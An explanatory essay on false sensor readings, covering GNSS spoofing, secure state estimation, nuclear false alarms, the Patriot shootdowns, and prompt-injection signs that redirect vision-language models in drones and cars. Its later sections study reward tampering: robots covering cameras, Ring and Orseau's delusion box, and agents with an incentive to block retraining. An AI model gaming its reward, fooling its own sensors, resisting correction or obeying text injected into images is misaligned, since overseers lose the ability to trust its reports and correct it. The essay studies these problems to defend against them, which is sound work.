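A vision-language model can read text in a camera image and may treat it as an instruction, so an attacker may not need to falsify the sensor's signal. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting misleading signs in view of systems that used such models for emergency drone landings, driving and tracking objects from the air. It also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle. An automated search found wording that could change the systems' decisions, and the attack worked better than earlier ones.

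In such an attack, the camera works correctly and the sign really is there. Comparing the image with lidar data would only confirm that a board stands beside the road. Ignoring all text would not work well either, because a car has to obey stop signs and diversion signs.

A more promising approach is to limit what the car will do in response to text. For example, a planner could obey signs that make the car more cautious, but never ignore a detected pedestrian because a sign marks the crossing as clear. An attacker could still use a false sign to stop the car where stopping is dangerous.

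### Signed signals, inertial sensors and challenges

A navigation satellite can add to its message a digital signature that receivers can check and outsiders cannot forge, as Europe's Galileo system does on its open signal. The signature proves where the message came from, but a receiver calculates distance from the message's arrival time. An attacker who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it one microsecond late adds about 300 m to the apparent distance from that satellite, and the signature remains valid. Signatures also don't prevent jamming.

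Bhatti and Humphreys recommend adding a receiver with two antennas, which can compare the directions the signals come from. Signals from an attacker's single transmitter all come from the same direction, whereas real signals come from all over the sky. An attacker could use several transmitters, but coordinating them would be much harder.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so a false satellite signal cannot affect them directly. But errors in an inertial position grow with time. If the error can grow by one nautical mile per hour, for example, a comparison with the satellite position has to tolerate that much drift, so a false position that drifts by 0.8 nautical miles per hour will pass. The check can also fail if a filter uses satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate, because the estimate then follows the false signal. EASA lists errors in such combined positions among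 the possible symptoms of spoofing. An aircraft therefore needs an inertial position that satellite data have not altered, or another reference such as ground-based radio beacons, which EASA wants air navigation providers to keep in operation.

The wind calculation that can expose a blocked pitot probe can also expose false positions. If false positions imply a ground speed of 700 kt while the true airspeed is 460 kt, the aircraft would need a tailwind of 240 kt. A false drift of 10 kt, however, looks like an ordinary change in the wind.

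In an active challenge, the system randomly changes something and checks whether the sensor responds. A radar, for example, can stop transmitting at unpredictable moments. If it still receives what looks like its own echo after real echoes have died away, another device is sending it. An attacker whose equipment reacts quickly enough can stop in time to avoid detection. The method also requires a sensor that transmits, so it doesn't work for cameras or GPS receivers.

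An industrial plant's controller can check for replayed readings by slightly varying a pump's speed, because replayed readings would not show the effect. Small variations take time to detect. Suppose each one should change the pressure by 1 unit and the random noise is typically 5 units. Averaging n independent responses reduces the noise to 5/√n, so it takes 225 responses for the expected change to be three times the remaining noise. Larger variations would be quicker to detect but would disturb the process more. At Natanz, the check would have had to run outside the infected controller, because the malware could override its normal program.

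### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Secure state estimation tries to recover the true state even though some readings are false. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when this is possible in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They use a linear model with p sensors:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

A describes how the state x changes from one step to the next, C gives the readings that state should produce, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings y. The attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them report any values. The software is given A and C but not a list of the falsified sensors.

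Recovery is guaranteed only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2q sensors would give different readings at some point during the observation period. Suppose instead that only 2q sensors can distinguish state a from state b. If the true state is a, the attacker can make q of these sensors report what they would report in state b. The same readings would result if the true state were b and the attacker had falsified the other q sensors to match a, so no software can determine which state is the true one.

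At most p sensors can distinguish any two states, so q must be less than p/2. Once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors, no method can guarantee recovery. The table below gives an example with five sensors and a true value of 100, where every sensor the attacker controls reports 120.

| False sensors | Readings | Median | What the software can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 100, 100, 120, 120 | 100 | The true value, if at most two sensors are false |
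| 3 | 100, 100, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | Some sensors are false, but not which |
| 5 | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | Nothing, because all the readings agree |

If three sensors are false, software that assumes at most two are false will choose 120 with high confidence. The last row shows the hidden attack on the power grid again, in which the attacker has changed every reading that could contradict the false estimate.

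A majority of honest sensors is necessary but not always enough. Suppose a ship has one GPS receiver and nine instruments that measure only speed or direction. Two positions 1 km apart produce different readings only in the GPS receiver. The condition requires the number of sensors whose readings differ, here one, to be more than twice the number of false sensors, so the system cannot guarantee recovery from even one false sensor, although the other nine are honest. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate false readings from any number of sensors below half the total. "Almost all" is used in its technical sense, which excludes special cases such as systems with speed sensors that give no information about position, and these sensors are common in real vehicles.

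The theorem has other conditions that matter in practice:

- The model is linear and exactly known, and honest sensors have no noise.
- The set of false sensors stays the same during the observation period.
- The initial state could be anything. A ship that knows which harbour it left has extra information, though this becomes less useful as dead-reckoning errors grow.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes estimators that allow for noise and timing errors. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives conditions for systems in which the attacker also falsifies commands. But *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a fixed set of false sensors and a known limit on their number.

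Finding the answer can also take too much computing. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of sensors whose falsification would explain all the readings. With 30 sensors, it has to check over a billion subsets in the worst case. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the residuals instead of the number of suspect sensors. For several sensors that measure one fixed quantity, this gives the median. In more complicated systems, the faster method can require stricter conditions than the exhaustive search.

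The limit on the number of false sensors is the hardest condition to verify. Fawzi and colleagues treat a falsified communication link like a falsified sensor, so sensors that share a link can all become false at once. On the yacht, a second GPS receiver would have accepted the same false signal as the first. At Natanz, the malware controlled the path from all the controller's sensors to its program, so more sensors on that path would not have helped.

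## Judging an alarm against other evidence

Staff at Natanz could have listened to the centrifuges and discovered that their screens were wrong. Evidence from outside a sensor system can expose a false reading even when every value inside the system agrees. Outside evidence can also do harm, because people may explain away a true reading that contradicts what they expect. Some of the best-documented cases come from nuclear early warning, where officers had only minutes to decide.

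### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov led the crew monitoring Oko, a new Soviet satellite system that detected the infrared light of missile exhausts. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

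Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws on Petrov's own account for three reasons to doubt the alarm: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at a tense time, a real American attack would not consist of a few missiles, and the satellite system was too new to have proved reliable. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. In Chatham House's account, poor weather instead prevented a visual check. Chatham House adds a less obvious reason for doubt, that the computer gave its warning the highest grade of reliability, which should have been technically impossible in those conditions.

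*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a physical explanation. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so sunlight reflected from clouds crossed a lot of air, which absorbed much of it. That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above the Earth. A line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, pointed straight at the sun.

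Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent far more light towards the sensor. If the clouds were high, there was also less air above them to absorb the light. Different clouds then lit up one after another, and the computer counted each as a launch.

Forden and colleagues say they are guessing that there were high clouds, but later events fit their explanation. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

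### Bayes' rule applied to an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much Petrov's reasons mattered. It gives the probability of an attack after an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = a × prior / (a × prior + f × (1 − prior))

The prior is the probability of an attack before the alarm. The chance of an alarm is a if there is an attack and f if there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 90% and f is 1 in 10,000 on any given night. On a quiet night with a prior of 1 in a million, the result is:

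0.0000009 / (0.0000009 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.009

An attack is then about 0.9% likely. If a crisis raises the prior to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm makes an attack about 90% likely. In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by a/f, or 9,000.

The prior is hard to choose because there is no record of nuclear surprise attacks to calculate it from. It was higher than usual in September 1983, because Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. Chatham House reports that Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at "50/50". With the illustrative values of a and f, those odds correspond to a prior of about 1 in 9,000.

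The small number of missiles was strong evidence against a real attack. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while almost all false alarms show only a few. The alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 instead of 9,000, and even in the crisis an attack is only about 8% likely. Distrust of the new satellites has a similar effect because it raises f. If f is 1 in 100, the probability of an attack given an alarm during the crisis is again about 8%, without considering the number of missiles.

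### When a silent radar is evidence

Ground radar could provide a second check. Suppose it misses 5% of real attacks and shows nothing on 99.9% of nights without an attack. Seeing nothing on the radar then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.05/0.999, or about 0.05.

| Evidence | Attack likely if prior is 1 in a million | Attack likely if prior is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | 0.9% | 90% |
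| Alarm showing only five missiles | 0.009% | 8% |
| Alarm, then silent radar | 0.045% | 31% |
| Five missiles, then silent radar | 0.00045% | 0.4% |

But radar cannot see through the Earth. At a distance d along the ground, it can detect only objects above a height of roughly:

h = R × (1/cos(d/R) − 1)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle d/R is in radians. For a radar 7,000 km from the launch site, h is over 7,600 km. If the missile never climbs above about 1,200 km, it stays hidden until it is within roughly 3,600 km of the radar. On an illustrative flight of 8,000 km lasting 30 minutes, it comes within that range after about 13 minutes. Until then the radar detects nothing whether or not there is an attack, so the lack of a detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

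The silence of the ground radar is a common but doubtful explanation for why Petrov distrusted the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) mentions it, but according to a note added to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), he made his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. At that point, missiles from Montana would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the silence could hardly have justified his decision, though it could confirm it later.

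### What a report of an attack would have triggered

Many accounts, including the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, agreed. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

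Podvig disagrees. The initial alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. There were at least three levels of command above Petrov's bunker, and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. He thinks the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he says in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

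Podvig's argument is stronger because it rests on how the system worked, while Blair's rests on a prediction of how frightened people would act. But Podvig also notes that almost no Soviet documents on such incidents exist, and a procedure doesn't guarantee that leaders will follow it. A larger false alarm might also have been more dangerous. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, worries that reflected sunlight could have produced hundreds of apparent launches, and that the Soviet Union might then have fired by mistake.

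The Soviet policy of waiting also affects how sure anyone needs to be. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm, and L the harm that acting would prevent if the attack were real. Acting is the better choice only if the probability of an attack exceeds:

F / (F + L)

If F is ten times L, the threshold is 91%. A country whose missiles can survive an attack loses less by waiting, so L is smaller and the threshold for launching is higher. The threshold can be very low for a precaution that does little harm if the alarm is false. If F is a thousandth of L, acting makes sense at a probability of 0.1%.

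### The radar contact before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating the Opana radar station in Hawaii. At 7:02 a.m. they detected a large group of aircraft. According to Elliott's testimony in the U.S. Congress' *Proceedings of Joint Committee*, they followed the group until it was 15 to 20 miles from the island, where echoes from the mountains hid it.

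At about 7:20 Lockard told Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the officer at the information centre, that the flight was the largest he had ever seen on the equipment, according to Monmouth Timeline. Tyler told him not to worry. The Japanese began bombing at 7:55.

Tyler had reasons for his answer. American B-17 bombers were due from the mainland that morning. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports from his testimony that he had heard a local radio station playing music through the night, which it did to guide incoming bombers, and that a recent alert had been called off. He was also only on his second day of training, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, and the radar could not tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In the U.S. Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*, he says he saw "nothing irregular" but adds that perhaps he should have done something.

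Like Petrov, Tyler preferred a common explanation to a rare one, but the size of the reported force supported Petrov's explanation and counted against Tyler's. Suppose the prior probability of an attack was 1 in 1,000, and that a contact this large had a 50% chance of appearing in an attack but only a 1% chance with friendly aircraft. The contact then multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, which raises its probability to about 5%.

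On those illustrative numbers, Tyler's guess was still more likely to be right than wrong. His mistake was to treat "probably friendly" as a reason to do nothing. A call to check on the bombers or warn the defences would have taken little effort, so even a 5% chance of an attack justified it. The defenders would have had about half an hour to prepare.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators have less chance to look for other evidence when software classifies a target seconds before they must act. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which classifies objects partly by how they move, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

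On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and showed it heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification request. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

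The British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had no wider view of air traffic, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft coming in to land. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

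On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. According to a 2005 Defense Science Board review, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The review also compared the roughly 41,000 sorties flown by coalition aircraft with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Even a system that misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 would produce about four false threats.

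The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final decision on whether to fire, but their screen already showed the wrong classification and they had little else to judge it by. More training in scepticism would have helped only if they could also have got other evidence in the minute they had to decide. Tighter classification criteria and a working data link would have been more useful.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

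Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the United States requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch, according to the Jamestown Foundation. RAND explains that satellites detect the hot gases from a launch and radar detects missiles in flight. As with dissimilar sensors in aircraft, something that causes a false alarm in one is less likely to cause one in the other. Sunlight on clouds, for example, could trigger a satellite alarm but would not produce a radar track.

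In the earlier illustrative example, the satellites give a false alarm on 1 night in 10,000 and the radar on 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same night once in 10 million nights, and a real attack triggers both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Two alarms therefore make an attack about 90% likely, even with a prior of 1 in a million.

That result depends heavily on the satellite and radar errors being independent. If 1% of the false satellite alarms come from a fault that also produces a false radar report, the figure falls to about 44%. Such a fault could be in a computer that handles both kinds of data.

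Confirmation also takes time, because radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which may since have been replaced, balances speed against certainty according to the type of attack. It requires warnings of attacks on North America to be unambiguous. For short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, it prioritizes speed and allows more false reports, because those missiles arrive sooner and the usual response is to take cover or try to intercept them.

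The instruction also requires operators of the overseas warning system to take two separate actions before releasing a report, to prevent accidental releases. In a crisis, a site commander may reduce this to one. That saves time but removes a check just when people are more likely to believe a false report.

People can also misjudge a rocket's purpose even when two sensors correctly detect it. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal, a claim that Forden accepts and Podvig doubts. Forden adds that Russian satellites would have shown no launches from the American missile fields. The absence of such launches was useful evidence against a large attack, while more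 radars would only have confirmed that the rocket existed.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Software simulating an attack for a test had somehow fed its data into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, later admitted the exact failure could not be reproduced.

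Petrov's argument about five missiles would not have helped here, because the simulation looked like the attack that officers expected. The agreement between command centres was also weak evidence, because their screens were all showing the same error. In a memorandum to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, officials explained that the system was designed to send such warnings to other centres automatically.

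Officers checked the satellites' raw data and contacted the radar stations, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, at least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles, then 200. NORAD constantly sent the other centres messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000", partly to test the lines. A faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with a 2. Testing the lines with these messages had therefore added a new way for a false alarm to occur.

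This time the numbers on the displays changed erratically and differed between centres. The sensors again showed nothing. Bomber crews still started their engines about two minutes after the first display, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. A Senate report found that all the command posts had become convinced the data were false, yet an officer then called a higher-level conference to assess the threat. The alert lasted about half an hour.

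A brief false display had appeared on 28 May, and the error returned on 6 June after NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the cause. Bomber crews started their engines again. Three false alarms in ten days far exceed the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 nights, or about one in 27 years. Faults cluster, so officers should raise f after one false alarm and keep it raised until they find the cause.

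Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts. He also claimed there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information, according to Time. The record only partly supports him, because the people who stopped each alarm had working sensors to consult and no serious crisis to make an attack seem likely. The National Security Archive cites political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or severe tension.

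### Commitments to human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

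These are political commitments that outsiders cannot easily verify, and they mostly concern who decides. They do not specify how much time the decision-maker must have or what evidence must be available. The two commitments from 2022 go further than the 2024 statement because they also cover actions that inform the decision. If they covered the decision alone, a president who sees only a processed display would have formal control but depend entirely on the software behind it.

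Even Perimeter, the much-feared Soviet backup command system, apparently left the final launch decision to people. Planners discussed a mode that could have ordered a launch automatically once certain conditions were met, including nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig finds that the idea lacked enough support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated this way.

Newer policies may leave less time for judgement. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that this may be meant to make an attacker uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures may not have changed. The Jamestown Foundation says China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first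 missiles land. A government that adopts such a policy cannot wait for explosions to confirm an attack, so it depends much more on its sensors.

### Whether software could make the judgement

Much of Petrov's reasoning could be automated. Software could compare the number of missiles detected with the number expected in an attack, allow for the satellites' record of false alarms, and calculate when a lack of radar detections becomes evidence against an attack. It would probably make that last calculation better than a frightened officer. Chatham House agrees that programmers could include factors such as the number of missiles, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation.

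The sunlight incident supports that doubt. Oko's designers knew that reflected sunlight could cause false alarms and chose the viewing angle to prevent them. If they had also written a program to judge the alarm, they would probably have given this cause too low a probability. Petrov didn't know about the reflection, but he could still distrust the system. A program can include "unknown fault" among its possible explanations, but somebody has to choose a probability for that fault, and a new system provides little data for the choice.

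Fixed rules also have weaknesses. A rule that dismisses any alarm of fewer than ten missiles would have caught the false alarm of 1983, but not the one of 1979, which came from a simulation of a larger attack. An enemy who learned of the rule could also evade it by launching only nine missiles at first.

Human judgement has a mixed record as well. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres a false order to go on alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. But people also dismissed the radar contact at Opana and shot down the Korean airliner in 1983. Chatham House notes that the Soviet pilot had reported flashing lights on the airliner, but the ground controllers did not reconsider.

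Petrov was an unusual safeguard. He was standing in for a sick colleague, had an engineering background and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Someone who had learned only to follow the display might have reported an attack. His superiors also gave others little reason to follow his example. They praised him at first but later reprimanded him over his paperwork, according to RFE/RL.

The calculation can therefore be automated more safely than the decision to trust it. Software should show operators the raw readings, the assumed prior and how far the result changes if that prior is wrong. They can then look for a cause the program left out, provided they have the time, the authority and enough practice to keep the skill. Neither a calculated probability of 90% nor an officer's instinct justifies an irreversible launch if the country can wait for more evidence. A Patriot crew facing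 a real missile cannot wait, so the system's designers have to make the classification reliable and provide a second source of identification before the crew sees the target.

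## Goals defined by sensor readings

A second source of identification helps a Patriot crew because they want to know what the target is. It would not help a machine whose goal is only to obtain a certain reading, because the machine would succeed even if it produced that reading by interfering with its own sensor. This is one kind of misspecified goal, a goal that does not give its designers what they wanted when it is achieved as written.

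### A robot that covers its camera

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 when its camera detects no dirt and 0 otherwise. It can clean the floor, which earns the reward 90% of the time and has a penalty of 0.2 for time and energy. It can also cover the camera, which always earns the reward and has a penalty of 0.05. The value of each action is the chance of getting the reward minus the penalty. All the numbers for this robot are illustrative.

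| Action | Value if the reward depends on the camera image | Value if the reward depends on the actual floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Cover the camera | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |

A robot that picks the action with the highest value covers the camera in the first case and cleans in the second.

A perfect camera would not change this, because a covered camera correctly records the inside of the cover, which has no dirt on it. Cleaning perfectly would raise the value of cleaning only to 0.8, which is still not enough. If the designers withheld the reward when the image is black, the robot could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens.

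Adding cameras helps by making it less worthwhile for the robot to cover them. If every camera must show no dirt and each cover carries a penalty of 0.05, covering six cameras is worth 0.7, the same as cleaning, and a seventh camera makes cleaning the better choice. But if the robot learns to cover cameras at half the penalty, it takes 13 cameras to make cleaning the better choice. If a dark image also counts as clean, the robot can defeat all the cameras at once by switching off the light, which is a common-cause failure that the robot itself brings about.

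The robot's choice also depends on its skill. A robot that succeeds in covering its camera only half the time gets 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 on average from trying, so it cleans. Covering becomes the better choice once it works more than 75% of the time. A robot could therefore clean properly throughout testing and start covering the camera after it becomes more skilful, with no change in its goal.

### The delusion box

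In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of the camera cover, which they called a delusion box. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument. An agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations. The box changes each observation on its way to the agent:

o = d(o_e)

Here o_e is what the environment sends and o is what the agent receives. The agent chooses the function d as part of its action, so it can choose one that always returns "no dirt".

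Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent and argued that three of them would use the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, and the box can hold that reward at its maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the box can supply those observations.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores when it correctly predicts its next observation, which is easy if the box always returns the same one.

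The exception was a knowledge-seeking agent, which scores by experiencing things it considered improbable. It would not consistently use the box.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. The maximum reward is 1, so trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is better when:

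P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.7, the agent uses the box once it is more than 77% sure that the box exists, and exploring can make it almost certain. Ring and Orseau wrote these arguments formally, but Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to the reward alone. It distinguishes the inner reward, which reflects the true state, from the observed reward, which is the only reward the agent receives. For the robot with the covered camera, the inner reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

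### Computing the reward from a model

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility, the quantity the agent maximises, in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. While they are out of sight, he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him because he knows it is not evidence about his own.

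This goes further than the model-based learning described earlier. The robot looking for a charger planned its route with a model, but such a robot can still get its reward from a sensor.

One of Hibbard's examples has a variable that is either true or false, and the agent can observe it directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess on one step matches the variable on the next. If it watches the variable, it can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the fourth, so its average score is:

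(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

The agent can also overwrite its own observations, but then it no longer sees the variable, and its average score falls to 0.5. If the score depended on the observation instead of the variable, the agent could overwrite each observation with its latest guess and score 1 every time.

An agent with a model-based utility therefore has a reason to protect its sensors, because it needs them to estimate the state. Hibbard points out that this doesn't hold if the environment is completely predictable and the agent has already learned an accurate model, since further observations are then no use to it.

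He also argues that the agent would not rewrite its utility function to make its goal easier, because it would judge the rewrite by its present function, under which the easier goal has no advantage. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program.

### What the model has to get right

Designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests they give a specification, such as a description or a set of images, which software later matches to part of the model. He acknowledges that nothing may match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

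A wrong match could be worse because the agent would keep working. Suppose that throughout the cleaning robot's training, the camera image showed dirt whenever the floor was dirty, and only then. The model may then contain one variable for dirt in the image and another for dirt on the floor, and both would fit "clean floor" equally well. If the software matches the goal to the first variable, covering the camera is worth 0.95 again. Training examples with a covered camera above a dirty floor would separate the two variables, but the designers would also have to think of the photograph and the light switch.

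Even when a goal is defined by the right variable, the model can estimate that variable wrongly. A planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose removing dirt is worth 1, pushing it under a rug carries a penalty of 0.1, and the model wrongly gives a 95% chance that pushing it there removes it. The estimated value is 0.85, so the robot does this instead of cleaning if cleaning has a lower estimate, although the true value is −0.1. Later observations can correct the model only if the robot sometimes looks under the rug.

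Such errors can be large. The lunar lander Hakuto-R estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about 5 km above the Moon's surface, so if its goal had been to bring its estimated altitude to zero, it would have met that goal without landing.

Hibbard illustrates his remedy with two small examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The examples show that a goal based on a model can remove the incentive to fool a sensor. Whether it does so in a real robot depends on the quality of the model and on finding the right variable in it.

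### Two kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent can change the program that calculates the reward, for example by editing the robot's software so that it always gives a reward of 1. It can also change the information that the program receives (input tampering), for example by covering the camera.

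An agent can also exploit a bad goal without tampering. If a robot earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up, it can tip out its dustbin and collect the same dirt again. Both the sensor and the program work correctly, but the goal is misspecified.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to find where an agent could benefit from tampering. An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

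In one example, an agent moves around a grid and earns a reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area. It sees four squares at a time. Visiting a special square lets it add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

They propose a remedy for each kind of tampering. To prevent changes to the reward program, the agent can judge every plan by the program it has now. A cleaning robot that considers editing its program would predict a dirty floor afterwards, which the current program does not reward. But this does not stop the robot from covering its camera if the current program relies on the camera image.

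One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The program can then withhold the reward if the history includes covering the camera. The simplest version rewards only one exact sequence of actions, but programming that sequence directly would usually be easier.

The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. Everitt and colleagues add that the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete, and that the reward program must interpret the beliefs correctly. For example, a model might store a 90% belief in "clean" and a 10% belief in "dirty" as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program that still reads the first number as "clean" would then reward dirty floors.

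An agent that foresees such a change may have an incentive to prevent further training of its model. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will stay in use.

They also point out a disadvantage of giving the reward program its own camera. If a robot navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, covering the camera stops it from seeing where it is going. With a separate camera for the reward, it could cover that one and still navigate. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward program to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

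Even if all these remedies work, the designers still have to choose the right task. In John Carpenter's 1974 film *Dark Star*, a talking bomb is stuck to a spaceship and about to explode. An astronaut persuades it that its senses may be inaccurate, so it cannot be sure it really received the order to detonate. The bomb postpones the explosion to think this over, but its purpose is still to explode, and it eventually does so while still attached to the ship.

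### The simulated hand and the diamond vault

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots to behave in ways people preferred, by having people choose the better of two short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem for this task by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. People could easily see what had gone wrong in this case once they knew about it.

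Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when people cannot see what has gone wrong. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for people to operate. An AI system controls it as follows:

1. A predictor takes a possible plan and produces the video that the vault's camera would record.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
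3. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted judgement.

The plan with the best-looking video may keep the diamond safe, or it may replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible but unsatisfactory, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may still fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

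Their alternative uses the predictor's internal calculations. If a plan interferes with the camera, the predictor must account for the interference to predict the video accurately, so its calculations should contain information about it. They want to train a "reporter", an additional output that uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

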